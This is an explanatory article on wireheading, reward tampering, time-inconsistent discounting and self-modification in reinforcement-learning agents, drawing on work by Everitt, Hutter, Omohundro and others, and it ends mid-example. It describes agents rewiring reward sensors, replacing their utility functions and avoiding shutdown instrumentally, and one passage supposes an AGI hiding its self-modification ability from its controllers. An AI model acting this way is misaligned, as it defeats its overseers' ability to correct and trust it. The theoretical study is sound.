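# Whether a utility-maximising agent would still care about the future after taking control of its own reward

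## What does it mean to ask whether an agent cares about its future reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and it chooses its actions to make the total reward large. The designer sets the rewards so that a high total goes with doing the task well. A capable agent might instead find a way to set the reward itself, leaving the task undone. Much of the theory on this subject concerns whether an agent would do this. It is less settled whether the agent would then protect its maximal reward against whatever might end it or become indifferent to everything that follows.

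*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits strings such as "Knight F3" and gets back a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function (the rule it uses to score how things are going) with one that always returns 1. The agent submits the command, and every position now gets a perfect score, even a lost one. What would the agent want next?

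One intuition is that an agent that controls its own reward would protect its perfect score, because someone could take it away by restoring the old reward function or switching the agent off. The opposite intuition is that the agent would have nothing left to want, because no event could change its score.

Everitt and colleagues allow that the agent might care only about surviving, which is their worst case, or, more benignly, might not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open the conditions for each outcome. Their model could not determine these conditions, because it lets only the agent change the utility function, so the agent never has to guard against someone else changing it back.

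### The agent, its environment and its sums

The standard model divides the world into an agent and an environment that take turns. At each time step, the agent sends an action (a chess move, say) and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent receives at that step. For a reinforcement learner, the percept consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and it is the only information the agent has to act on. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given the history.

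To compare actions, the agent needs a belief and a utility function. The belief gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action. The utility function, in this model, scores each history with a number between 0 and 1. Reward is the special case in which the utility function returns only the last reward received, and the chess agent starts with this function. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in other choices, because a utility function over whole histories can take into account what the agent did as well as what it received.

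The agent looks further ahead than one step. Write $u_1, u_2, u_3, \dots$ for the utilities at successive steps from now on. The value of a course of action is the expectation

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \dots\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each utility once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a utility of 1 that arrives two steps late counts for 0.81. Since no single utility exceeds 1, the whole sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this case. A utility function that always returns 1 reaches that ceiling exactly, so by its own measure the chess agent could not have done better with any sequence of moves.

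The same sum can be written recursively, with the value of an action equal to the expected utility of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the value of whatever follows. The two forms agree as long as the utility function stays fixed. Once the agent can rewrite the function, the designer has to decide whether to evaluate the second term with the old function or the new one, and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on that choice.

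Much of the formal work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward maximiser. AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced the percepts it has received so far, halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length. It uses this mixture to predict future percepts, then picks the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, but the model is useful to theorists because AIXI never fails for lack of skill or computing power, so whatever it does follows from its objective and its assumptions about the world. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) concede that practical agents are rarely perfect reasoners and warn against reading too much into the idealised results.

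AIXI is assumed to stand outside its environment, which bears directly on the chess agent. It sends out actions and receives percepts, but nothing it does can change its own workings. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that traditional models of rational action share this separation. But a physical machine's memory, sensors and code are part of the world, and a sufficiently versatile machine can change them. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, therefore modified the AIXI picture by giving the agent a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its percepts before it receives them, and by making its code part of the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it.

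### Where the agent could interfere

Some procedure computes the reward from the position on the board, a percept carries the reward to the chess agent, and the utility function turns that percept into the number the agent maximises when it chooses a move. The agent could interfere with any of these three parts.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a second chess example, in which a judge looks at the board and issues 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent perceives only the reward its sensors report, $r = d(\check{r})$, where $\check{r}$ is the judge's number and $d$ is whatever happens to it on the way to the agent. A working sensor passes the number on unchanged, so $d(\check{r}) = \check{r}$. If the agent rewires the sensor, $d$ can return 1 for every input. The judge still scores each game correctly, but the score no longer reaches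 the agent.

The agent could also leave its sensors alone and edit the chess program so that it awards 1 after every move. The sensors would still report the reward accurately, but the reward would no longer have anything to do with chess. This kind of change tends to last. Everitt and Hutter observe in the 2018 report that overwriting the reward signal raises the reward at a single time step, while rewriting the reward function can keep raising it at later steps.

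The command in the opening example instead leaves the chess program and the sensors in working order. After a lost game, the percept still includes a low reward, but the agent's utility function no longer depends on it.

The reward function and the utility function do different jobs, though they are easy to confuse, especially when both are code on the same computer. The reward function produces the reward, while the utility function defines what the agent is maximising. For a reinforcement learner, the utility function specifies only that more reward is better. According to the 2018 report, if such an agent correctly foresees how changes to itself would alter its later behaviour, it will try to preserve its utility function but make no effort to preserve its reward function, because a rewritten reward function that produces more reward still serves the goal of getting more reward.

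The difference also matters after the takeover. If the agent has altered its sensors or the chess program, somebody can repair them, the reward can fall, and the agent's utility function will then give a lower score. If the agent has replaced the utility function with a constant, no later percept can lower the score. Much of the disagreement between the two intuitions comes from people picturing different alterations.

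*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives a finer division, with six points at which an agent might intervene: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the process that generates observations, the agent's belief about the state of the world, and the procedure that updates that belief. The last two are relevant when the designer bases reward on what the agent believes. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for believing that the room is tidy could edit that belief in its own memory. All six points are on the physical path by which reward is computed and delivered, called the reward channel here. The utility function is at the end of that path and is not part of it.

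### What counts as wireheading

Taking over one's own reward is usually called *wireheading*, a term from neuroscience. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes an experiment, published by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard regards the delusion box as a precise analogue for reinforcement learners, because there too an action raises the observed reward. He finds no equally exact analogue for agents without a reward signal, so the word applies to them only loosely.

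Authors define wireheading differently. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, so they call the command in their chess example a hedonistic self-modification instead. The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* is stricter. It applies the word only to direct tampering with the reward signal and uses separate terms for fooling the sensors and for changing the reward function. Majha and colleagues define wireheading most broadly of the three, as any corruption of the agent's internal structure that yields maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal.

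In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong proposes that an agent wireheads when it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal that the channel was meant to measure. His example is an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It is wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, sets every barometer to a high reading, or builds small pressurised domes around the barometers. Flooding the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible, but it would not be wireheading, because it would raise the air pressure. Armstrong acknowledges that "narrow" is a matter of degree. If the domes grew and merged until they covered the planet, at some point this would stop being wireheading. The definition also depends on the designer's intention. If the designer wanted only a high reading, an agent that forced the reading up would be doing what was intended.

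*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mostly avoids the word "wireheading". It uses "reward tampering" instead, which it divides into tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information that the function receives. More recent usage is similar. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement process, and treats it as one kind of reward hacking, the broader category of exploiting loopholes in a reward function.

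From here on, *wireheading* means raising the reward received by interfering with its measurement or delivery, without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Rewiring sensors and editing a chess program both qualify. An agent that replaces its own utility function is engaging in *self-modification*. The distinction matters because the two acts result in agents with different objectives.

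### Reward, the state of the world, and "care"

Not every agent that maximises something maximises reward. In their 2016 paper Everitt and Hutter set two definitions side by side for an agent that takes a single action. The reward maximiser scores an action by the reward it expects to observe. The utility agent scores it by the expected utility of the state of the world that results:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid a\,] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(s) \mid a\,]$$

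Here $a$ is an action, $r$ the reward the agent then observes, $s$ the state of the world that follows, and $u$ the utility function over such states. The agent's belief supplies the probabilities for both expectations. Suppose that honest play wins 60 per cent of games and loses the rest, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Both agents then value honest play at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose also that rewiring the sensor guarantees an observed reward of 1 but forfeits the game. The reward maximiser values rewiring at 1, so it rewires the sensor. The utility agent values rewiring at −1, because the game is lost and $r$ does not appear in its formula, so it plays chess. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user the most pleasant delusions and cut them off from the real world. The reward maximiser would enter the machine and the utility agent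 would not. The practical drawback of the utility agent is that somebody must write down $u$, which is easy enough for chess but very hard for a goal such as making people happy.

Here, an agent "cares about" some feature of the future if a difference in that feature would change what it chooses. This doesn't imply that the agent feels anything, though words like "want" and "care" can suggest that it does. Majha and colleagues use "care" in the same non-psychological sense when they write that an agent doesn't care about influencing its observations if those observations have no causal effect on its reward.

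The caring may be indirect. A chess agent may have no term for survival in its utility function and still avoid the off switch, because it cannot win games once it is switched off. According to a 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. An agent that cannot prevent its own shutdown therefore has no instrumental goal to prevent it, however much reward it would lose.

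A lack of care is harder to infer from behaviour. Everitt and Hutter note in the 2018 report that an agent that does nothing to stop its utility function from being corrupted can be described either as incompetent at pursuing its goal or as indifferent to the corruption. Indifference is also different from wanting to stop. Suppose that the chess agent can either let its machine shut down at midnight or block the shutdown, and that it values both options at exactly 10. Its objective gives no reason to prefer either, so the program's tie-breaking rule decides. If the values are 10 and 9.999, an exact maximiser always takes the option worth 10. No loss is too small to affect its choice, so a threat to its reward in the distant future will affect what it does today unless discounting has reduced that threat to nothing.

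## How does an agent weigh rewards that lie in the future?

The formula for value in the first section multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. The rule comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937 to model how a person compares consumption now with consumption later. His short article was mainly about measuring utility, according to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, quote him as calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the rule anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled the formula for compound interest.

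Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who uses such a formula to make the best plan will still want to follow it later. His answer depends on whether the person weights a future event by its date or by how far away it is. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or may weight it by the number of days until then. The birthday's importance stays the same as the date approaches, but a weight based on delay changes every day, and the person's view of what to do changes with it.

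### Ways of discounting

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use a notation that covers both cases. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that an agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. At time $k$, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t \ge k} d_t^k\, r_t$$

and at time $k+1$ it chooses again, possibly with different weights. The common forms of discounting are these:

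| Discounting | Weight $d_t^k$ | What the agent counts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma^{\,t-k}$, with $0<\gamma<1$ | Each further step of delay costs the same fraction |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, with $\kappa>0$ | The first steps of delay cost a larger fraction than later ones |
| Constant horizon | 1 if $t-k<H$, otherwise 0 | The next $H$ rewards in full, nothing after them |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if $t<m$, otherwise 0 | Every reward before date $m$ in full, nothing after it |
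| Power | $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$ | Later dates count less, by a schedule that never moves |
| None | 1 | All rewards equally |

Constant-horizon and fixed-lifetime discounting look alike on the first day. After that, a constant horizon stays the same distance ahead of the agent, while the end of a fixed lifetime gets closer.

If an agent doesn't discount future rewards, their total can be infinite. Rewards of 1 at every step and rewards of 0.5 at every step both add up to infinity if they continue for ever, so the agent cannot rank them by their totals. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this by admitting only environments in which expected rewards die away. Hyperbolic discounting has the same problem, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, though raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1 makes the sum finite.

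Geometric weights always have a finite total, but the choice of $\gamma$ strongly affects how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.90 if it arrives 10 steps late and about 0.37 if it arrives 100 steps late. With $\gamma = 0.5$, these values fall to about 0.001 and $8 \times 10^{-31}$.

The weights sum to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks. The sum is 2 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that counted 100 rewards in full and ignored the rest would also have a total of 100, which is why $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as an *effective horizon*. The horizon is not a cut-off, since with $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards that arrive 100 or more steps late still carry 37 per cent of the total weight. Its length in time depends on how long a step lasts. A hundred steps take less than two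 minutes if the agent acts once a second, and more than three months if it acts once a day.

Even the agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ would avoid a loss 100 steps away if doing so required no sacrifice, but it would give up at most $8 \times 10^{-31}$ of a unit of reward now to save one unit then. An agent with a constant horizon of two steps would be indifferent to the loss until it was one step away.

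### When the best plan changes

Suppose someone can have 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31 days. Many people would wait the extra day for the larger sum. But many of the same people would take 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow, even though after 30 days the first choice is the same as the second.

A hyperbolic discounter with $\kappa = 1$ per day shows this pattern. At the start it values the 100 dollars at $100/31 \approx 3.23$ and the 110 dollars at $110/32 \approx 3.44$, so it plans to wait. Thirty days later, it values the 100 dollars at 100 and the 110 dollars at $110/2 = 55$, so it takes the smaller sum, even though it has learned nothing new. A geometric discounter, whatever its $\gamma$, compares 100 with $110\gamma$ on both days and so makes the same choice each time.

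The example is incomplete evidence about people, as Frederick and colleagues point out, because the experiments asked subjects about both choices at once and did not bring them back a month later to see whether they had changed their minds. The second result follows from the first only if people discount the same way from one month to the next.

That condition matters for geometric discounters too. Suppose that an agent uses $\gamma = 0.95$ per day now but will use $\gamma = 0.85$ once the 30 days are up. It now plans to wait, since $110 \times 0.95 = 104.5$, but it will later refuse, since $110 \times 0.85 = 93.5$. It abandons its plan even though its discounting is geometric at each moment.

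An agent's discounting is *time-consistent* if, in every environment and after every history, the plan that its earlier weights favoured is also the one that its later weights favour. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for each time $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The agent may scale all its weights up or down together as it gets older, but the ratios between them have to stay the same.

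One direction of the proof is short, because doubling all the weights doubles the value of every plan and doesn't change their ranking. For the other direction, suppose the agent can choose between a reward $r_1$ at time $t_1$ and a reward $r_2$ at time $t_2$, with both dates still ahead at time $k$, and that the agent at time 1 values the two rewards equally. If the ratio of the two weights is different at time $k$, the agent will by then strictly prefer one of the rewards. A slight increase in the other reward makes the agent at time 1 plan for that one, but the agent at time $k$ will still abandon that plan. The ratio therefore has to be the same at both times. Since this applies to every pair of dates, all the weights share a single factor $\alpha_k$.

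Strotz's result follows in a few lines. Suppose that the weight depends on the delay alone, so that $d_t^k = f(t-k)$ for some function $f$. The theorem, applied to times 1 and 2, gives $f(t-2) = \alpha_2 f(t-1)$ for every $t \ge 2$. Writing $n$ for $t-2$ and $\gamma$ for $1/\alpha_2$,

$$f(n+1) = \gamma f(n), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(n) = \gamma^n f(0).$$

Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same number, which is geometric discounting, or no discounting if that number is 1. Strotz had proved the equivalent for a consumer in continuous time. In his version, a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if they still give the two years the same relative importance as they did in 1956.

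*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes exponential (or geometric) discounting as the only temporally consistent form. This is true when a reward's weight depends on its delay. An agent that assigns weights to fixed dates is also consistent, whatever the weights are, because the ratios between them do not change as time passes. Fixed-lifetime and power discounting both work this way. Power discounting also lengthens the agent's horizon with age. With $\beta = 2$, the remaining weights at step $k$ add up to roughly $k$ times the current one, so an agent 1,000 steps old looks about 1,000 steps ahead.

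Small departures from consistency do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, as the agent at time 1 measures it, can't much exceed the sum of the differences between the weights the agent uses from one step to the next. Rounding errors in a geometric discounter are therefore harmless, though large departures from consistency can be ruinous.

### An agent that postpones for ever

In Lattimore and Hutter's example of ruin, the agent can move up or right at each step. Moving right gives no reward and takes the agent to the next step. Moving up gives a single reward, after which the agent receives nothing more. That reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, growing at every step but never reaching 1.

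An agent with a constant horizon of $H = 2$ counts the present reward and the next one in full. At the first step it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it moves right, intending to move up next time. At the second step it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it moves right again. Waiting one more step is always better by this measure, so the agent keeps planning to collect the reward on its next move and never receives anything.

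A geometric discounter that waits $t$ steps values the result at $\gamma^t (t+1)/(t+2)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that value is 0.5 for taking the reward at once, 0.6 for waiting one step, 0.6075 for two and 0.5832 for three. The agent plans to wait two steps, does so, and receives a reward of 3/4. A larger $\gamma$ makes it wait longer, though always for a finite time. Without discounting there is no best time to stop, because waiting one more step always gives a larger reward.

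Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues produced similar behaviour in a simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017). Their agent is a variant of AIXI that already knows its environment and plans by sampling possible futures. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required taking a different action six steps in a row. Over 200 steps, the patient policy earned 33,000 and the impatient one earned 792. Geometric discounters chose one policy or the other depending on $\gamma$ and never went against their previous plan. One hyperbolic discounter, with $\kappa = 1.8$, planned at every step to take the 4 now and start work on the 1,000 at the next step, so it never started.

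The agent postponed at only one of the eleven values of $\kappa$ that Lamont and colleagues tried. That particular value means little, because a larger $\kappa$ made the agent more far-sighted in their runs, although by the formula it should do the opposite. The run does show that an approximate planner can postpone in this way, though in a toy environment built to tell short-sighted agents from far-sighted ones. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which amounts to a constant horizon. They add that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games have rewards that keep improving with delay.

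### One agent as a series of players

At every step, the postponing agent makes the best move according to its weights at that step. Its mistake is to expect its later self to carry out the plan. Economists call such an agent *naive*, and they call an agent that correctly predicts its own change of mind *sophisticated*. Strotz put the underlying idea strongly: "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals." Each of these individuals has its own way of weighing rewards at one date against rewards at another.

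Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses one action and wants to maximise the value of the whole reward sequence under its own weights. In their small example, the first player can move down, which yields rewards of (4, 0, 0) over three steps, or move right and let the second player choose between (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 3). The first player gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, while the second gives the last two steps weights of 3 and 1.

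| Rewards | Value to the first player | Value to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | (no choice to make) |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent moves right hoping for 9, but gets 5 because its second self chooses differently. A sophisticated agent works backwards from what its second self will do, concludes that moving right is worth only 5, and moves down for 8.

A policy is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if, after any history, no single player could do better by changing its own action while all the others keep to the policy. If there is a last step, one can find such a policy by starting there and working backwards. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists even when the series of players never ends, as long as the rewards far ahead matter less and less.

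There may be more than one equilibrium. The agent that postponed for ever has exactly two once it understands its situation. If a player expects the next one to take the reward, it prefers to wait, because the reward will be larger. If it expects the next one to wait, it prefers to take the reward now, because it cares about nothing beyond the next step. The players who would take the reward therefore alternate, either at odd steps or at even ones. The agent collects 1/2 at the first step if they are the odd ones and 2/3 at the second step if they are the even ones, and both are better than nothing. Lattimore and Hutter find little work on how players would settle on one equilibrium, and they count this as another reason to give an agent consistent discounting from the start.

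Inconsistency also complicates the computation. Standard reinforcement learning and the recursive form of value in the first section both depend on Bellman's principle of optimality, which is that the rest of a best plan is itself the best plan from that point on. The principle fails when successive selves disagree, so Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, devised algorithms that work backwards from the last step to find an equilibrium instead. They warn that a designer can introduce inconsistency by accident, since almost any change to a consistent objective may make it inconsistent.

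Experiments have also tested learning agents with other discount functions. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends one family of reinforcement learning methods to general discounting and reports that its time-consistent method outperformed an earlier inconsistent one.

### Would an agent change its own discounting?

In the three-step game, the first player would get 9 instead of 8 if it could force the second to choose the rewards 1, 1, 3. It would therefore give up as much as 1 unit of value to bind its later self. Strotz called this *precommitment*, and began his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks to be tied more tightly if he begs for release. Strotz's own example was having his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by receiving it sooner.

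Binding a later self to a plan has a drawback when the future is uncertain. Strotz thought this was why people do not do it more often. Lesmana and Pun make the same point about machines. They argue that events may differ from what the agent expected when it made the plan, and that the longer the plan runs, the less it may suit those events.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that gives a reward $t$ days away the weight $1/(1+t)$. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at $16/2 = 8$ and $30/3 = 10$, so it wants its later self to wait. On Tuesday it will value them at 16 and $30/2 = 15$, so its later self will choose the 16. If the AGI can edit its own code, it could prevent this directly on Monday.

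The agent can prevent this on Monday by rewriting its weights as

$$\frac{1}{1+t+m}$$

where $m$ is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday $m$ is 1, the two options are worth 8 and 10 again, and the agent waits. The rewrite attaches each weight to a fixed date, which is exactly what Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires.

The rewrite makes the agent's later selves steadily more patient, because they must use the weights it had on the day of the rewrite. On that day, a reward one day later counts for half as much as an immediate one. After 98 days, it counts for 0.99 times as much, so the agent has not become a geometric discounter. Its later selves value a reward in the distant future far more than an unmodified agent of the same age would.

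Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might leave its weights alone. Its designers may have blocked such changes, or its goals may include a dislike of being changed. It may be able to bind its later self in other ways, such as by reducing that self's intelligence or information so that it has to follow the earlier plan. This could easily backfire, since a weakened self may also make bad decisions about things the plan didn't foresee. The AGI may want to hide its ability to modify itself from the people who control it, or may have something more urgent to do. Finally, elapsed time depends on speed and gravity, so a later self could in principle slow the clock on which $m$ depends by travelling fast.

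It is unclear how often this problem would arise. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an AGI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, it will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But training may not tend to produce the most numerous kind of function, and the standard formulation of reinforcement learning uses a geometric discount factor, which is consistent. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an AGI could inherit inconsistency from human preferences. The evidence for inconsistency in humans is mixed. Frederick and colleagues found that estimated discount rates fall as the delay gets longer across all studies, but that this trend disappears when they exclude studies with delays of a year or less.

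An agent that already discounts geometrically has no such reason to change. Suppose its $\gamma$ is 0.5, and it will later choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1.5 one step after that. It now prefers the 1, because the 1.5 counts for only 0.75, and its later self will agree. If it raised its $\gamma$ to 0.99, its later self would wait for the 1.5, which is a mistake by its present standards. An impatient agent therefore has a reason to stay impatient, as long as it judges the change by its current utility function. Following Stephen Omohundro's work on AI drives, Miller and Yampolskiy allow an exception when other agents respond to an agent's preferences. For instance, an agent that visibly changed itself to hate giving in to blackmail could protect itself from blackmailers.

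### Discounting as a chance of death

A discount factor can serve purposes other than expressing impatience. *Decoupling Time and Risk* notes that it can represent uncertainty about when the process will end, and that it makes learning more stable by shrinking the errors that come from distant rewards. Uncertainty about the end is also an old explanation for human behaviour. Frederick and colleagues quote the economist John Rae, who wrote in 1834 that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals" when observing that people in dangerous occupations save little.

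Lattimore and Hutter describe how geometric discounting fits this idea. Suppose that an agent doesn't discount at all, but has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of dying at every step and receives nothing afterwards. The chance that it is still alive after $n$ steps is $\gamma^n$. Its expected total reward is then

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

which is the geometric sum again. The effective horizon becomes a life expectancy. An agent with a 1 per cent risk per step can expect to collect 100 rewards.

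*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends the idea to other discount functions, each corresponding to a different distribution of end times. A fixed lifetime corresponds to an end time the agent knows in advance. Hyperbolic weights can arise when the risk of ending at each step is constant but unknown. If an agent considers every per-step survival chance $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, its chance of surviving $n$ steps is the average of $\gamma^n$ over that range, which is $1/(n+1)$.

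An agent that reasons this way need not be inconsistent. After surviving $m$ steps, it has evidence that its risk is low, so its chance of surviving $n$ more becomes $(m+1)/(m+n+1)$. This is proportional to $1/(1+n+m)$, the same function that Miller and Yampolskiy's AGI writes into itself. The agent changes its plans only if it goes back to $1/(n+1)$ at every step, ignoring the evidence from its own survival.

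All these versions fix the risk in advance, but a real agent can often change its risk through its actions. For example, a machine might earn a reward of 1 at every step and have a 1 per cent chance of breaking down for good after each one. It can spend the current step on a repair, which earns nothing but cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent from then on. If the designer has written the risk into the formula as $\gamma = 0.99$, the machine values carrying on at 100 and the repair at $0.99 \times 100 = 99$, because the formula applies the same $\gamma$ whatever the machine does, so it declines the repair. If the risk is instead part of the environment and the machine doesn't discount, carrying on is still worth 100, but the repair is worth $0.999 \times 1000 = 999$.

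Lattimore and Hutter note that earlier work by Shane Legg and Hutter puts risk and preferences about timing into the environment, so it needs no discount function. This allows much more complicated preferences but removes the designer's direct control over how far ahead the agent looks. It also brings back the infinite totals, since a machine that could remove all its risk would expect to collect rewards forever. A designer who keeps a $\gamma$ to prevent this must make it reflect impatience alone, because a $\gamma$ that also allowed for breakdowns would count the same risk twice.

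## If an agent can change its own goals, which goals judge the future?

A geometric discounter has no reason to change its discount factor if it judges the change by its present utility function. Similarly, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost every sufficiently advanced system will protect its whole utility function from modification, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later self still pursues it. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designer explicitly counteracts it.

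The chess agent in the first section seems to be a counterexample to Omohundro's argument, since it replaced its utility function as soon as it found the command. The argument assumes that an agent predicts its later self will act on the new function, and that it judges the results by the function it has now. If either assumption fails, the agent may have no reason to protect its goals.

### Hibbard's proof

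Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of the argument. He had designed a utility function that gave an agent no reason to deceive its own sensors, and he wanted to know whether the agent might rewrite that function and deceive itself after all. In his model, a policy $\pi$ reads the history $h$ and returns an action together with the policy $\pi'$ that will make the next choice. Its value is

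$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\,v(\pi', h')\,]$$

where $h'$ is the history after the action and the next observation. The agent follows a policy $\pi^*$, which always returns the action and successor with the highest value.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that $\pi^*$ always returns itself as the successor. He assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor overwrite the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

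The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent would do strictly better by handing over to a different policy $\pi'$. Then $\pi'$ must be worth more than $\pi^*$ after at least one observation. Both values include the same utility for the history up to that point, so the difference must come from what the two policies choose next. But $\pi^*$ makes the most valuable choice after every history, so $\pi'$ cannot choose anything better.

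The result covers changes to the discount factor as well as the utility function. It doesn't stop the agent from improving its beliefs. Hibbard points out that an agent cannot use its existing predictions to determine whether different predictions would be more accurate. It has to learn that from past observations, which the model already allows.

The proof that an agent will keep its present policy depends on the assumption that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends this assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. Without it, the proof shows only that keeping the present policy is one of the best options, and the agent might still choose another that it values equally.

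### Three ways to value the same future

Everitt and colleagues (2016) split each action into two parts. One part acts on the world, such as a chess move, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can leave itself unmodified by selecting its current policy or utility function again. The model exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time, so a guarantee that the agent makes no harmful change also covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

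Ordinary learning is not self-modification in this model. A chess program that plays differently after losing a game still follows the same policy, because a policy maps whole histories to actions and the lost game is part of the history.

Write $u_t$ for the utility function in force at time $t$, and $h_k$ for the history up to and including step $k$. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which calculate the value of an action at time $t$ as follows:

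| Agent | Value | Utility function that scores step $k$ | Who the agent assumes will choose later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$ | The one in force after step $k$ | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)\right]$ | The present one | Its present policy |
| Realistic | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)\right]$ | The present one | Whatever policy is then in force |

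The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ is calculated as if the agent will keep following its present policy even if it modifies itself, while $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ uses the policy that each modification installs. The choice between them makes little difference to the hedonistic agent, which has an incentive to change its utility function either way.

An agent designed as if it were outside its environment, like AIXI, will typically be ignorant. "Ignorant" here describes the formula the agent maximises, so an agent could know exactly what a modification would do and still be ignorant, because the sum it maximises leaves this out. The ignorant agent resembles the naive planner of the previous section, which expected its later selves to carry out its plan, and the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated one.

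### One example, three agents

A comment on Anja Heinisch's 2012 blog post *Universal agents and utility functions* gives a simple example. An agent chooses A or B twice, and its payoff depends on the pair of choices. Between the two choices, a program predictably replaces the payoffs stored in the agent's memory.

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs at the first choice | 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
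| Payoffs at the second choice | −1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

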